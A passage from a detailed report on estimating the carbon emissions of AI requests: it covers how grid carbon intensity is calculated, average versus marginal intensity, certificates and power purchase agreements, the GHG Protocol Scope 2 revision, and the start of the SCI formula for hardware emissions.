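| Price tracks energy | Probably too high for models with large profit margins | Measured energy for each named model |

A company could remove nearly all of these by publishing the energy per million input, cached and output tokens for each model, in the same format as its prices. Customers could then multiply those figures by the token counts on their bills. The company wouldn't have to reveal the model's size, its chips or its batch sizes, though competitors would learn something about its costs. It would need to state what equipment the figures cover and update them when the service changes.

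*New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026), from the smaller provider Berget AI, describes a way to calculate emissions for each request, which shows that finer reporting is possible. For closed models, AI Energy Score's *Submission Portal* lets a company run the benchmark on its own machines and upload the logs, and only the energy results become public. Independent researchers would then have an energy figure for each model, but it would be measured at a batch size of one, unlike the service that customers use.

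Boris Gamazaychikov, who runs the Sustainable AI Group, told Heatmap News that he hopes companies that think CLEER is wrong will prove it with data. CLEER's developers say they would replace their estimates with any trustworthy measurements a company published for its own models.

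## How a grid's carbon intensity is calculated

Multiplying metered or estimated electricity use, in kilowatt-hours, by the grid's carbon intensity gives emissions in grams of CO2e. No instrument measures carbon intensity for a whole grid, so analysts calculate it from how much electricity each kind of power station generated and each kind's *emission factor*, the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour.

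### Averaging a small grid

Ember, an energy think tank that publishes free electricity data, bases its figures for American and Indian states on a short list of emission factors from a 2014 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Here are five of them, applied to a hypothetical grid that generates 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in a day.

| Source | Generation | Emission factor | Emissions |
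|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 20 GWh | 820 g/kWh | 16,400 t |
| Gas | 40 GWh | 490 g/kWh | 19,600 t |
| Nuclear | 15 GWh | 12 g/kWh | 180 t |
| Wind | 15 GWh | 11 g/kWh | 165 t |
| Solar | 10 GWh | 48 g/kWh | 480 t |
| Total | 100 GWh | | 36,825 t |

Dividing the emissions by the generation gives 368 g/kWh. If G is the generation from each source and f its emission factor, then

I = Σ (G × f) ÷ Σ G

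This is the grid's average intensity. The marginal intensity, which describes one extra kilowatt-hour, needs a different calculation. Coal supplies a fifth of this grid's electricity but produces 45% of its emissions, so the result depends heavily on which fossil fuel the grid burns. If gas replaced all the coal, the average would fall to 302 g/kWh without any new clean power. The United States shifted from gas to coal in 2025, when gas became more expensive. American fossil generation rose by 0.9% that year, but power sector emissions rose by 3.1%, according to Ember's annual report, *Global Electricity Review 2026* (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026).

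### What the emission factor includes

Ember's numbers are *life-cycle* factors. They include emissions from mining and transporting the fuel, methane leaks and building the power station, so the factors for wind and nuclear power aren't zero. A *direct* factor covers only what the station emits while it runs. Suppose that burning the fuel accounts for 760 of coal's 820 grams and 370 of gas's 490. With direct factors, the example grid's carbon intensity is then 300 g/kWh, nearly a fifth lower than with life-cycle factors.

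The gap is usually smaller in Germany. Schäfer, Cerdas and Herrmann (2023), in *Towards Standardized Grid Emission Factors*, reviewed 48 studies and found that life-cycle factors raised the German average by 2% to 13%. The invented grid gets twice as much power from gas as from coal, and a larger share of gas's emissions than of coal's occurs before the fuel reaches the power station.

Companies that follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used rules for corporate emissions, need both numbers. They report emissions at the power station in Scope 2, which covers purchased electricity, and the rest in Scope 3, which covers the supply chain. Electricity Maps' *Guides and resources* recommends direct intensity for Scope 2 and the difference between life-cycle and direct intensity for Scope 3. For the invented grid, that means 300 g in Scope 2 and 68 g in Scope 3. A company that put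 368 g in Scope 2 and 68 g in Scope 3 would count the supply chain twice.

Even emission factors of the same type can differ a good deal between databases. *Carbon intensity of electricity* (Citterio, Golinucci and colleagues, 2026) compared the main databases for Europe and the United States. For direct emissions from coal, the highest database median was 36% above the lowest, and for gas it was 116% above. For life-cycle emissions, the gap ranged from 101% to 631%, depending on the technology.

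Some of these differences come from accounting rules. The IEA's direct factors for biomass can exceed 2,000 g/kWh because they include the carbon dioxide from burning plants, while most other sources use a factor near zero on the grounds that the plants absorbed that carbon as they grew. For a grid that gets 5% of its electricity from biomass, using a factor of 2,000 g/kWh instead of one near zero would raise the average by about 100 g/kWh.

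A grid's carbon intensity depends partly on the period over which warming is measured, because methane warms the climate strongly but briefly. Schäfer and colleagues found that including greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide raised the German average by 4% to 6% when warming was measured over 100 years, and by 11% to 15% over 20 years. The result also depends on how emissions are divided between heat and electricity at power stations that sell both. In earlier German studies, that choice changed the average by about 10%.

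Schäfer and colleagues combined eight such choices in 2,304 ways, and Germany's average carbon intensity for 2020 ranged from about 200 to 600 g/kWh. Some combinations are deliberately extreme, such as assigning all of a heat-and-power station's emissions to its heat, so the range overstates the disagreement between serious sources.

### Imports, exports and flow tracing

The calculation so far gives the carbon intensity of electricity generated in a region, but a data centre may use electricity from a neighbouring region. Suppose region A generates mostly from hydro and wind at 50 g/kWh, and region B mostly from coal at 600 g/kWh. Each uses 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) every hour.

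In the first hour, A generates only 80 MWh and imports 20 from B. The electricity used in A then has an intensity of

(80 × 50 + 20 × 600) ÷ 100 = 160 g/kWh

In the second hour the wind picks up, and A generates 130 MWh and exports 30 MWh to B. A's carbon intensity returns to 50 g/kWh. B's falls from 600 to 435 g/kWh because B now uses 70 MWh of its own generation and 30 MWh from A.

| | Region A | Region B |
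|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated, both hours | 50 g/kWh | 600 g/kWh |
| Electricity used, first hour | 160 g/kWh | 600 g/kWh |
| Electricity used, second hour | 50 g/kWh | 435 g/kWh |
| Electricity used, average of both hours | 105 g/kWh | 518 g/kWh |

This method is called *flow tracing*. *Real-Time Carbon Accounting Method for the European Electricity Markets* (2018) adapted it from a technique for sharing out transmission losses. It assumes that all the electricity entering a region mixes completely, so exports have the same carbon intensity as local use. With more than two regions, region B's exports to region A may include power that B bought from region C, so the software has to solve the equations for all the regions together. Complete mixing is a convention, since nobody can follow individual electrons, but it assigns every gram of emissions exactly once.

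Flow tracing needs hourly data. Over the two hours, A exported 10 MWh more than it imported. An analyst who saw only that net figure would conclude that A used none of B's coal power and calculate A's carbon intensity as 50 g/kWh, less than half the correct 105 g/kWh.

Citterio and colleagues cite flow-tracing studies of Austria and Slovakia, which generate a lot of low-carbon electricity but also import from Poland and the Czech Republic. These imports made the carbon intensity of the electricity they used higher than that of the electricity they generated. Trade matters less for a large country that generates most of its own power. In the studies that Schäfer and colleagues reviewed, it changed Germany's average carbon intensity by between −4% and +3%.

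The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tries to avoid the problem by drawing its regions so that little power crosses their borders. Its database of American power plants, eGRID, groups plants by where they supply electricity. According to EPA's *Frequent Questions About eGRID*, a plant in Utah belongs to the Californian region because its electricity goes to Los Angeles.

### Losses on the way to the meter

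Cables and transformers lose some electricity as heat, so a power station has to generate more than a kilowatt-hour for each one that arrives. The EPA puts these losses at 4.2% for the United States in 2023. Correcting for them means dividing the intensity by one minus the loss:

368 ÷ (1 − 0.042) = 384 g/kWh

A data centre's PUE doesn't include these losses, because it covers only the electricity measured at the site's own meter. A large site connected directly to high-voltage lines probably loses less than the average customer, so 4.2% may be slightly too high for it. Power stations also use some of their own output for pumps and fans. In one German study, subtracting this electricity from the total raised the average carbon intensity by about 5%.

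### A year or an hour

An annual average doesn't show how widely a grid's carbon intensity varies within the year. Schäfer and colleagues calculated Germany's carbon intensity for every quarter of an hour from 2018 to 2021. The highest value was 94% above the average for its year, and the lowest value in each year was around 60% below that year's average.

Carbon intensity can vary as much within a single day on a grid with a lot of solar power, such as California's, which gets more than 30% of its electricity from solar. The shares below are invented for a sunny spring day on a similar grid, and the emission factors are Ember's.

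| Source | Noon | 8 pm |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 70% | 0% |
| Gas | 10% | 60% |
| Wind | 10% | 15% |
| Nuclear | 10% | 10% |
| Hydro | 0% | 15% |
| Intensity | 85 g/kWh | 300 g/kWh |

A request that uses 1 Wh would cause 0.085 g of emissions at noon and 0.30 g in the evening. Batteries narrow the gap. If they stored noon electricity and lost 15% of it, they would deliver the rest in the evening at about 100 g/kWh. If batteries replaced gas for a fifth of the evening supply, the evening intensity would fall to about 222 g/kWh.

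Using hourly instead of annual carbon intensity makes little difference to a year's total. Schäfer and colleagues tested this on a battery research factory in Braunschweig, whose electricity use rises during the working day. Matching each quarter-hour of use to the grid's intensity at that time gave 177.2 tonnes of CO2e for 2021, 3.8% less than the 184.2 tonnes they got by multiplying the year's use by the annual average. The difference should be even smaller for a data centre with steady demand, because it draws about as much power when the grid's intensity is high as when it is low. Annual averages are therefore good enough for a company's yearly report, but not for deciding when to run a batch job.

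### Who publishes the numbers

| Provider | Coverage | Time resolution | What the figures describe | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity Maps | More than 200 zones | Hourly, live | Average intensity after flow tracing; life-cycle factors by default | Commercial API |
| WattTime | Regions worldwide | Every five minutes | Mainly marginal intensity | API, partly free |
| Ember | 215 countries, plus American and Indian states | Monthly and yearly | Average intensity of generation; life-cycle factors | Free download |
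| IEA | Countries worldwide | Yearly, from 1990 | Direct emissions; corrections for losses and trade sold with them | Paid licence |
| EPA's eGRID | United States, in 27 subregions | Yearly | Direct emissions of each region's power stations | Public domain |
| ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators | Most European countries | Hourly or finer | Generation by fuel, with no emissions | Free |

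ENTSO-E's data are useful for carbon accounting only after the calculation at the start of this section is applied to them, as Ember does for its monthly European figures.

The company Electricity Maps collects live data from more than 100 grid operators and estimates whatever is missing, so some of its hourly values are modelled. Its *Concepts and parameters* explains that users get life-cycle figures unless they ask for direct ones, which is easy to overlook when filling in a Scope 2 report.

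Licences also affect which source people use. Under the terms of the IEA's *Emissions Factors 2026* (2026), a company needs an enterprise licence to publish its results in an annual report, and a separate agreement to calculate a client's footprint. Ember's and the EPA's data are free, so they are the easier choice for an open-source calculator.

The EPA's data are also old. The agency planned to release its 2024 figures in January 2026, but by the end of July the latest available were still for 2023.

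### Two answers for the same kilowatt-hour

For 2025, Fulghum and colleagues give an average of 384 g/kWh for the United States, a mid-range grid, and 670 g/kWh for India, which gets 71% of its electricity from coal. Upstate New York has a clean grid. EPA's *Summary Data* (2025) gives its 2023 rate as 243 pounds per megawatt-hour, or 110 g/kWh (one pound per megawatt-hour is 0.4536 g/kWh). That rate covers only direct emissions, so a life-cycle figure would be somewhat higher.

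The IEA also published estimates for 2025, in IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026). They count carbon dioxide alone.

| | Ember, 2025 | IEA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 210 g/kWh | 170 g/kWh |
| World | 458 g/kWh | 435 g/kWh |
| India | 670 g/kWh | 695 g/kWh |

A kilowatt-hour used in the European Union causes 170 or 210 grams of emissions, depending on the source. Ember's figure is higher because it uses life-cycle factors and counts more gases. For India, however, Ember's figure is lower even though it counts more kinds of emissions. One possible reason is that Ember estimates coal emissions from the type of plant and coal, using factors that it acknowledges miss the lower efficiency of older plants.

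Published averages for a single country also differ. Schäfer and colleagues collected those for Germany in 2020 and found that the lowest was 31.5% below the highest. Germany's environment agency publishes four, ranging from 369 to 432 g/kWh. By switching from the agency's highest figure to the IEA's, a company could cut its reported emissions by nearly a third without using less electricity.

Mixing sources within one comparison is worse, because differences between sources then look like differences between grids. Berget AI's calculator takes 8 g/kWh for Sweden from the IEA and 337 for Germany from Ember. The lowest factor in the first table is 11 g/kWh, for wind, so no grid calculated from that table could come out lower. The Swedish figure therefore almost certainly counts only direct emissions, and the German one counts life-cycle emissions. Sweden would still be far cleaner on any consistent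 basis, but by a smaller ratio.

A report should state the source, year, type of factor and region for its carbon intensity figure, as in "384 gCO2e/kWh, Ember, 2025, life-cycle, United States". It should also say whether the figure includes imports and grid losses. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a 20% difference between two AI services comes from the services or from the choice of carbon intensity figures.

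Carbon intensity can vary widely within a state. New York State contains three eGRID subregions, with rates of 110 g/kWh upstate, 393 in and around New York City and 539 on Long Island. A single figure for the state would be badly wrong for a data centre in any of them, and the EPA recommends using the subregion's rate for purchased electricity.

### When nobody knows where the server is

Users of a commercial chatbot usually can't find out which data centre processed their question. CodeCarbon looks up the location of the computer it runs on, which works if the model runs on that computer. If the model runs on a remote server, the lookup would return the user's grid instead of the server's. For example, a question typed in Paris may be processed in Virginia. Cloud customers who choose a region for their service can use that region's carbon intensity.

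Otherwise, the tool has to assume an intensity or let the user choose one. Pathania and colleagues' SEAL estimates only energy and leaves the user to apply a regional intensity. The CLEER dashboard defaults to the intensity of on-site gas, which suits a data centre with its own turbines but is too high for most grids. If the provider is known, its company-wide average is another option, but it may not match a particular service. Google's average of 345 g/kWh covers everything it runs, and Gemini's servers may be in cleaner or dirtier places than the rest.

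A world average of 458 g/kWh is a reasonable last resort if the tool also shows a range. It gives 0.46 g for a 1 Wh request, but the true figure could be 0.11 g in upstate New York or 0.64 g in eastern Wisconsin, where eGRID's rate is 637 g/kWh. Location alone can therefore change the estimate almost sixfold.

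## Which carbon intensity to use: average or marginal, location or contract

An average carbon intensity describes the electricity a region used over a period. It doesn't show how much emissions change when a data centre starts or stops a job, and it ignores any clean power that the data centre's owner has paid for. Anyone converting an AI workload's kilowatt-hours into emissions must therefore choose between average and marginal intensity, and separately between the intensity of the local grid and that of the electricity the company has contracted for. Either choice can change the result severalfold.

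### The emissions of one more kilowatt-hour

*Marginal intensity* is the change in a grid's emissions divided by the change in demand that caused it:

I_marginal = ΔE ÷ ΔD

The invented grid in the previous section generates 100 GWh a day at an average of 368 g/kWh. If demand rises by 1 GWh and gas stations supply it, emissions rise by 490 tonnes, so the marginal intensity is 490 g/kWh. The average rises only from 368 to 369. The marginal intensity can also be close to zero. Grid operators sometimes order wind or solar farms to generate less than they could because the grid can't use or carry the power, a practice called *curtailment*. Extra demand at such a time uses power that would otherwise be wasted.

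*Planning for the evolution of the electric grid* (Gagnon and Cole, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of marginal intensity. The *short-run* kind treats the existing power stations and lines as fixed. The *long-run* kind also includes the effect of demand on which power stations companies build and retire. Suppose a new data centre on the example grid uses 100 GWh a year. At first, gas stations supply all of it, at 490 g/kWh. If the extra demand later leads developers to build wind farms that supply 60 GWh of it, gas supplies the other 40 GWh and the intensity falls to about 203 g/kWh.

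The choice between short-run and long-run factors depends mostly on how long the change in demand lasts. *Energy Emissions Accounting Methods Can Determine Whether Direct Air Capture with Storage* matches short-run factors with brief changes, such as extra air conditioning on a hot day, and long-run factors with large, steady loads that last for years. Gagnon and Cole put the dividing line for most of the United States at about five years.

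### Estimating something nobody can observe

Nobody can observe marginal intensity, because it depends on what the grid would have emitted without the extra demand. The simplest short-run estimate divides the change in emissions from one hour to the next by the change in demand. If demand rises by 1,000 MWh and emissions rise by 450 tonnes, the estimate is 450 g/kWh. But suppose wind generation also fell by 200 MWh in that hour, and gas power stations generated 1,200 MWh more, at 375 g/kWh, to cover both changes. One extra kilowatt-hour of demand would then have caused 375 g of emissions. The estimate is too high because it includes emissions from the gas generation that replaced wind.

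Commercial providers try to separate such effects with predictive models trained on past grid behaviour and market prices, as Wiesner and Kao (2025) explain in *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity*. Different models can produce very different estimates for the same hour.

Long-run estimates come from a capacity expansion model, which simulates what power companies will build, close and run over the coming decades. An analyst runs the model once without the new demand and once with it, then divides the difference in emissions by the difference in electricity use. Gagnon and Cole used such a model to test the three kinds of intensity. They added 31 patterns of demand to a simulated American grid, some mostly by day and some mostly by night, and followed each for 20 years. They compared the simulated change in emissions with the change predicted using each kind of intensity.

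| Intensity used for the prediction | Typical error | Typical error when averaged over the same 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run marginal | 131 g/kWh | 131 g/kWh |
| Average | 201 g/kWh | 174 g/kWh |
| Short-run marginal | 476 g/kWh | 376 g/kWh |

Most of the simulated changes were between 200 and 500 g/kWh, so an error of 476 g/kWh makes the short-run figure useless for this purpose. It overestimated emissions for every pattern because it left out the wind and solar farms built because of the new demand. The average was more accurate, partly by luck. It included hydro and nuclear stations, which didn't supply any of the new demand, and underestimated the share from wind and solar, and these two errors roughly cancelled out.

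The test favours the long-run figure, because the same model produced both the prediction and the answer. It shows that a long-run intensity summarises the model's forecasts well, but the real grid could develop differently if gas became cheaper or new wind farms couldn't get a connection.

The difference between short-run and long-run marginal rates matters in policy too. *Short-run marginal emission rates omit important impacts of electric-sector interventions* (Gagnon, Bistline and colleagues, 2022) responds to a study that had applied a short-run rate of 591 g/kWh to American targets for electric vehicles. It gives a long-run rate of 286 to 336 g/kWh, or 200 to 286 if drivers charged mostly by day. A new data centre is more like those vehicles than like an air conditioner on a hot day, because it adds demand for many years.

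### Moving a job from California to Ontario

Average and marginal intensity can give opposite advice about where to run a job. Sukprasert, Bashir and colleagues (2024), in *On the Implications of Choosing Average versus Marginal Carbon Intensity Signals*, use California and Ontario as an example. Ontario gets most of its electricity from nuclear and hydro stations, so its average intensity is about a fifth of California's. Those stations can't respond to a short-term increase in demand, so gas stations do. In California, extra demand can often use solar and wind power that operators would otherwise curtail. (One passage of the paper has the two regions the wrong way round, but the averages it gives fit this version.)

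The intensities below are invented but follow that pattern. A company moves a job that uses 1,000 kWh from California to Ontario.

| | California | Ontario | Effect of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average intensity | 250 g/kWh | 50 g/kWh | 200 kg less |
| Marginal intensity | 100 g/kWh | 400 g/kWh | 300 kg more |

The job's footprint, calculated with average intensity, falls from 250 kg to 50 kg. But California's power stations emit 100 kg less and Ontario's emit 400 kg more, so total emissions rise by 300 kg.

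The two results differ by 500 kg because average accounting spreads that amount over other customers. Ontario's stations emit 400 kg more, but only 50 kg of that is added to the company's footprint. The other 350 kg very slightly raises the footprints of Ontario's other customers. In California, the stations emit only 100 kg less, but the company's footprint drops by 250 kg, so the remaining customers' footprints rise by 150 kg in total.

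The marginal result depends on the hour and the size of the job. After sunset, gas would probably be the marginal source in both places. If both had a marginal intensity of 400 g/kWh, moving the job would not change emissions, though the company would still record a saving of 200 kg. Sukprasert and colleagues also point out that California's spare solar and wind power couldn't supply a large new load around the clock, so gas would supply much of it.

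### How often the two disagree

Sukprasert and colleagues compared hourly average and marginal intensities for 65 regions in 2022. In 36 of them the two were negatively correlated over the day, so hours with low average intensity tended to have high marginal intensity. Only one region had a strong positive correlation.

They then simulated a one-hour job that could wait up to 24 hours. Scheduling by average intensity cut emissions by 18% as measured by average intensity, and scheduling by marginal intensity cut them by 11% as measured by marginal intensity. In both cases, emissions rose when measured by the other intensity. Shifting work between regions cut emissions by both measures, by about 87% on the intensity the scheduler used and by less on the other.

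These savings are upper limits, since the simulated scheduler knew every future intensity exactly and could send a job to any of the regions. The disagreement may also come partly from the data, because Electricity Maps supplied the averages and WattTime the marginal figures, and the two organisations build their estimates differently. Still, a company that schedules with one intensity and reports with the other could easily make its reported footprint worse.

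On a sample day in Arizona, marginal intensity was almost flat while average intensity varied a good deal. In Virginia, the reverse was true. A scheduler using marginal intensity would do nothing useful in Arizona and would move most of its flexible work to the night in Virginia. Moving one job is a short-run change, but if many companies moved jobs this way for years, the change would be long-run. Virginia's planners would need more generating capacity at night, when there is no sun, and might build gas plants.

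### The argument over marginal signals

The argument for marginal intensity is that only it describes how moving a job would change emissions, which is what someone deciding whether to move the job wants to know. Microsoft and WattTime have both promoted it for this reason. *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time* (2026), which sends language-model requests to different grids, uses WattTime's marginal data and argues that averages systematically misestimate the effect of any decision that moves load. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) agrees that marginal factors are correct in theory for such decisions, but describes averages as more stable.

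The main objection to marginal figures is that nobody can check them. Electricity Maps worked with marginal data for close to a decade and stopped offering it in 2025. The company's *About marginal emissions* gives doubts about accuracy as the reason and cites two grid operators. The German operator 50Hertz considers it impossible to check afterwards whether a marginal signal was right, and the American operator PJM does not guarantee the accuracy of its own figures. *From power markets to reality* (Corradi, 2025) goes further and argues that the idea of a single marginal power station is too simple for a real grid. WattTime acknowledges that marginal emissions cannot be measured directly. Both organisations have an interest in the dispute, because Electricity Maps now sells only averages and WattTime supplies marginal data.

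This is a serious defect in an audited annual report. It matters less for a scheduling decision, where the alternative can be verified but doesn't measure what the decision depends on. The company that moved its job to Ontario could prove its 200 kg saving to any auditor, but that would not show that the move cut emissions by 200 kg.

Forecasting is a bigger practical problem, because a scheduler has to choose in advance when to run a job. Average intensity often follows a daily pattern. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows* (2025) compared two days in January 2023, one week apart, and found similar curves for average intensity but very different ones for marginal intensity. In *Learning-Augmented Competitive Algorithms for Spatiotemporal Online Allocation with Deadline Constraints* (2024), real forecasts of marginal intensity were less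 accurate than forecasts of the average, probably because forecasting marginal intensity requires predicting which hours operators will curtail power.

Google's system for shifting work, described in *Carbon-Aware Computing for Datacenters* (2021), used forecasts of average intensity. Their mean error ranged from 0.4% to 26%, depending on the location and how far ahead they extended. *Let's Wait Awhile* (2021), which Wiesner co-wrote, also used average intensity, though it acknowledged that marginal intensity better captures the effect of shifting work.

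By 2025 Wiesner had turned against marginal intensity even for shifting work. Wiesner and Kao propose measuring *excess power* instead, meaning electricity that a grid generates or could generate but has no use for. In their example, an invented grid has solar, gas and slow-moving coal stations. Between 8:10 and 14:30 it has surplus solar power, and both measures favor using it. Between 3:00 and 8:00 the coal stations generate more than the grid needs because they can't slow down in time. Marginal intensity is high then, which discourages use, even though using the surplus would cause no extra emissions.

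That example is weaker than it looks. If extra demand causes no extra emissions, the marginal intensity is zero by definition. The mistake is to look up which kind of power station is at the margin and assign its emission factor, as some estimates may do. A real grid also has to balance supply and demand at every moment, so operators would have to export the surplus, store it or turn something else down.

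Their point about quantity is much stronger. Suppose a grid has 50 MWh of surplus solar power and a marginal intensity of zero, and a company moves 200 MWh of work there. The first 50 MWh cause no extra emissions, but gas supplies the other 150 MWh, so the whole job averages 368 g/kWh. The marginal figure doesn't show how much work the grid can take before the surplus runs out. The risk grows when many companies move work in response to the same signal at once.

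One advantage of excess power is that operators can measure much of it. California's grid operator publishes hourly curtailment by source and cause, and Great Britain, Australia and parts of continental Europe publish similar data. But when a grid has no surplus, excess power is zero all day and does not help in choosing between an hour when coal is at the margin and an hour when gas is. Batteries complicate both measures, because a job that uses surplus solar power at noon may leave less energy stored for the evening.

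### Certificates and power purchase agreements

Location-based accounting uses the average intensity of the grid where the electricity is drawn. Market-based accounting uses the intensity of the electricity that a company has bought by contract. The Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol has required both totals for Scope 2 since 2015 wherever contract information exists.

The usual instrument is an *energy certificate*, called a renewable energy certificate in the United States and a guarantee of origin in Europe. A wind or solar farm receives one certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates and can sell it separately from the electricity. The buyer cancels the certificate so that nobody else can use it, and counts one megawatt-hour of its own consumption as renewable.

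A *power purchase agreement* (PPA) is a long-term contract to buy a particular power station's output at an agreed price, usually together with its certificates. The steady income helps a developer borrow money, so a PPA signed before construction can help get a wind farm built. The market-based method treats this the same as buying a certificate from a thirty-year-old hydro station, even though that purchase almost certainly doesn't help get anything built. According to WattTime's *GHGP Scope 2 Revisions General Info FAQ* (2025), the rules are being revised partly because of concern that certificate purchases don't correspond to real cuts in emissions.

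Certificates also change the intensity for everyone who doesn't buy them. If companies hold certificates for all 10 GWh of solar power on the example grid, the other 90 GWh, called the *residual mix*, average 404 g/kWh, compared with 368 for the whole grid. A customer without certificates who used 368 would count some of the solar power a second time. On that grid, a company that uses 1 GWh and holds certificates for 80% of it reports 368 tonnes by the location-based method and 81 tonnes by the market-based one.

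### The Gemini prompt on the local grid

Google's published 0.03 g for a median Gemini prompt is a market-based figure. It uses an intensity of 94 g/kWh, which Google would get if contracts supplied 73% of its electricity with no emissions and the rest had the average intensity of its local grids, 345 g/kWh. The recalculation below changes only the intensity and keeps the energy at 0.24 Wh.

| | Market-based (published) | Location-based |
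|---|---|---|
| Carbon intensity | 94 g/kWh | 345 g/kWh |
| Emissions from electricity | 0.023 g | 0.083 g |
| Emissions from hardware | 0.010 g | 0.010 g |
| Total | 0.033 g | 0.093 g |

The location-based total is almost three times the published one. Hardware's share of the total falls from 30% to 11%, which would change an engineer's view of whether to save electricity or keep servers in service for longer.

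The location-based total for a prompt answered on a particular grid could differ a good deal from this average. At the EPA's rates, it would be 0.036 g in upstate New York and 0.163 g in eastern Wisconsin.

Contracts also account for part of the 44-fold fall in emissions per median prompt. The location-based intensity of Google's grids fell by only 6% between 2023 and 2024. At those intensities, emissions from electricity would have fallen about 35-fold, only slightly more than energy use did.

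Neither total measures how much Google's contracts reduce emissions. The reduction could be larger than the difference between the two totals if a contract caused a new wind farm to replace a coal station, and it would be zero if Google had bought power from wind farms that would have run anyway. The location-based total is better for comparing Gemini with a competitor's model, because a company can't lower it by spending more on certificates.

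### The revision of the Scope 2 rules

The GHG Protocol began revising its Scope 2 rules in 2022 and opened a public consultation on a draft in October 2025. The draft, described in GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), keeps both methods but tightens each. For the location-based method, companies would have to use the most precise intensity that is free, public and from a credible source. The market-based method would have two main new requirements.

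*Hourly matching* would require large organisations to match their certificates to the hours in which they use electricity. Suppose a data centre on the example grid uses 1 MWh every hour, or 24 MWh a day, and its owner buys certificates for 24 MWh of solar power generated over eight daylight hours. Current rules let the owner claim 100% clean power and report no emissions. With hourly matching, the certificates would cover only the 8 MWh used in those eight hours. The other 16 MWh would be counted at the residual mix's carbon intensity, giving 6.5 tonnes of emissions, compared with 8.8 tonnes by the location-based method.

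*Deliverability* would require certificates to come from a power station whose electricity could plausibly reach the buyer's grid. According to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026), some supporters cited reports that Norway sells the rest of Europe certificates for far more electricity than its cables could carry there.

Neither proposal was popular among the nearly 1,100 people and organisations that responded.

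| | Support | Little or no support |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly matching, all who gave a rating | 22% | 70% |
| Hourly matching, companies | 12% | 82% |
| Hourly matching, non-profit organisations | 49% | 45% |
| Deliverability, all who gave a rating | 30% | 59% |
| Deliverability, companies | 19% | 71% |

Companies, which would have to do the extra work, gave almost half of the ratings. Without their ratings, support for hourly matching would still be only about 31%.

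Among the opponents of hourly matching, 87% worried that it would discourage companies worldwide from buying clean energy, and 86% that it would cost too much to administer and audit. Others pointed out that many countries have no system for issuing hourly certificates. The most common objection to deliverability was that companies could no longer invest in the dirtiest grids, where a new wind farm might cut emissions most. Retailers with hundreds of small sites also worried that they could no longer combine their demand across regions to support one large PPA.

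Supporters replied that a claim to run on solar power at night is misleading, and that hourly matching would create demand for storage and for clean power stations that run around the clock. Some critics thought the proposals didn't go far enough, because companies could still claim power from old wind farms and dams. Modelling studies of the "three pillars" of clean procurement find that hourly matching and deliverability work together with a requirement that the power stations be new, which the draft didn't include.

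The rules that make a footprint most accurate may not be the ones that encourage the largest emissions cuts. A company in Ireland that pays for a solar farm in India may cut more emissions than one that pays for an Irish wind farm, but the Indian solar power never reaches its servers. It would be more honest to report the avoided emissions separately than to subtract them from the footprint. The GHG Protocol held a separate consultation on how to measure the emissions impact of electricity projects, and the protocol's working group will reconsider how companies should report such investments, according to Trellis' *What’s next for the GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul*.

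In July 2026 the board that oversees the standards asked for more work on several market-based approaches instead of adopting the draft. In *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026), Argus Media expected a second consultation before the end of the year and a final standard in 2027. Three weeks later, in *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Accounting Consultation Feedback*, Nellissery and Todea (2026) expected the consultation no earlier than the second quarter of 2027. At the start of December 2026 the 2015 rules still apply, so a company can still match its certificates over a whole year.

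Hourly data is spreading anyway. The Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for corporate climate targets, has left hourly matching optional for now. But its new rules will require major electricity users to disclose how closely their use matches renewable generation hour by hour (Wright, 2026, *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*). Google already tracks its clean energy by the hour, using certificates that record when the electricity was generated (Stauffer, 2026, *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*). If Google published an hourly matched intensity for Gemini, readers could see how much of the difference between 0.033 g and 0.093 g comes from clean power available while the servers were running.

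### Which factor for which question

| Question | Carbon intensity to use |
|---|---|
| What is this service's footprint? | Location-based average, with the market-based figure beside it |
| Where should a service run for years? | Long-run marginal intensity of each region |
| Where should a short job run now? | Short-run marginal intensity, with excess power where operators publish it |
| When should a job that can wait run? | Forecast short-run marginal intensity or excess power |

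A footprint divides up emissions that have already happened, so the shares should add up to the total, which they do with average intensity but not with marginal. If every customer on the example grid used the marginal 490 g/kWh, their footprints would add up to 49,000 tonnes a day, a third more than the grid emits. The current Scope 2 rules also prohibit marginal factors in the location-based total. A report should give both the location-based and market-based Scope 2 figures, since the market-based figure could be low even for a coal-powered data centre if its operator buys enough certificates.

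Long-run marginal intensity is in principle the best figure for choosing where to put a new service, and Gagnon and Cole have published projections of it for the contiguous United States. Elsewhere, an operator may have to rely on the average and a judgement about what the region is likely to build. The average alone would favour places like Ontario, but a large enough data centre there could keep gas-fired power stations running for years.

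Most chatbot requests can't wait for cleaner power, but an operator can sometimes send them to another region if the servers there have room. Batch jobs, such as summarising an archive overnight, can wait. A cautious operator could move these only when both average and marginal intensity favour the move. In the 36 regions where Sukprasert and colleagues found a negative correlation between the two, such hours will be uncommon, and the operator will often do better to run the job straight away. The exception is when the grid operator reports surplus power and the job is small enough to run entirely on the surplus.

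## Sharing out the emissions of making hardware and training models

Carbon intensity accounts for the electricity a request uses, but making the hardware and training the model also cause one-time emissions before the first request arrives. Giving each request a share of these emissions requires estimating how much work the hardware or the model will do over its lifetime.

### The SCI formula for hardware

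The Green Software Foundation's SCI specification shares out a device's embodied emissions by time and by how much of the device the software occupies:

M = TE × (TiR ÷ EL) × (RR ÷ ToR)

- TE, total embodied emissions, is what making and disposing of the device emits.
- TiR, time reserved, is how long the software holds the device.
- EL, expected lifespan, is how long the owner expects to keep the device installed.
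- RR, resources reserved, is the number of processors, GPUs or other units that the software holds.
- ToR, total resources, is the number of such units in the device.

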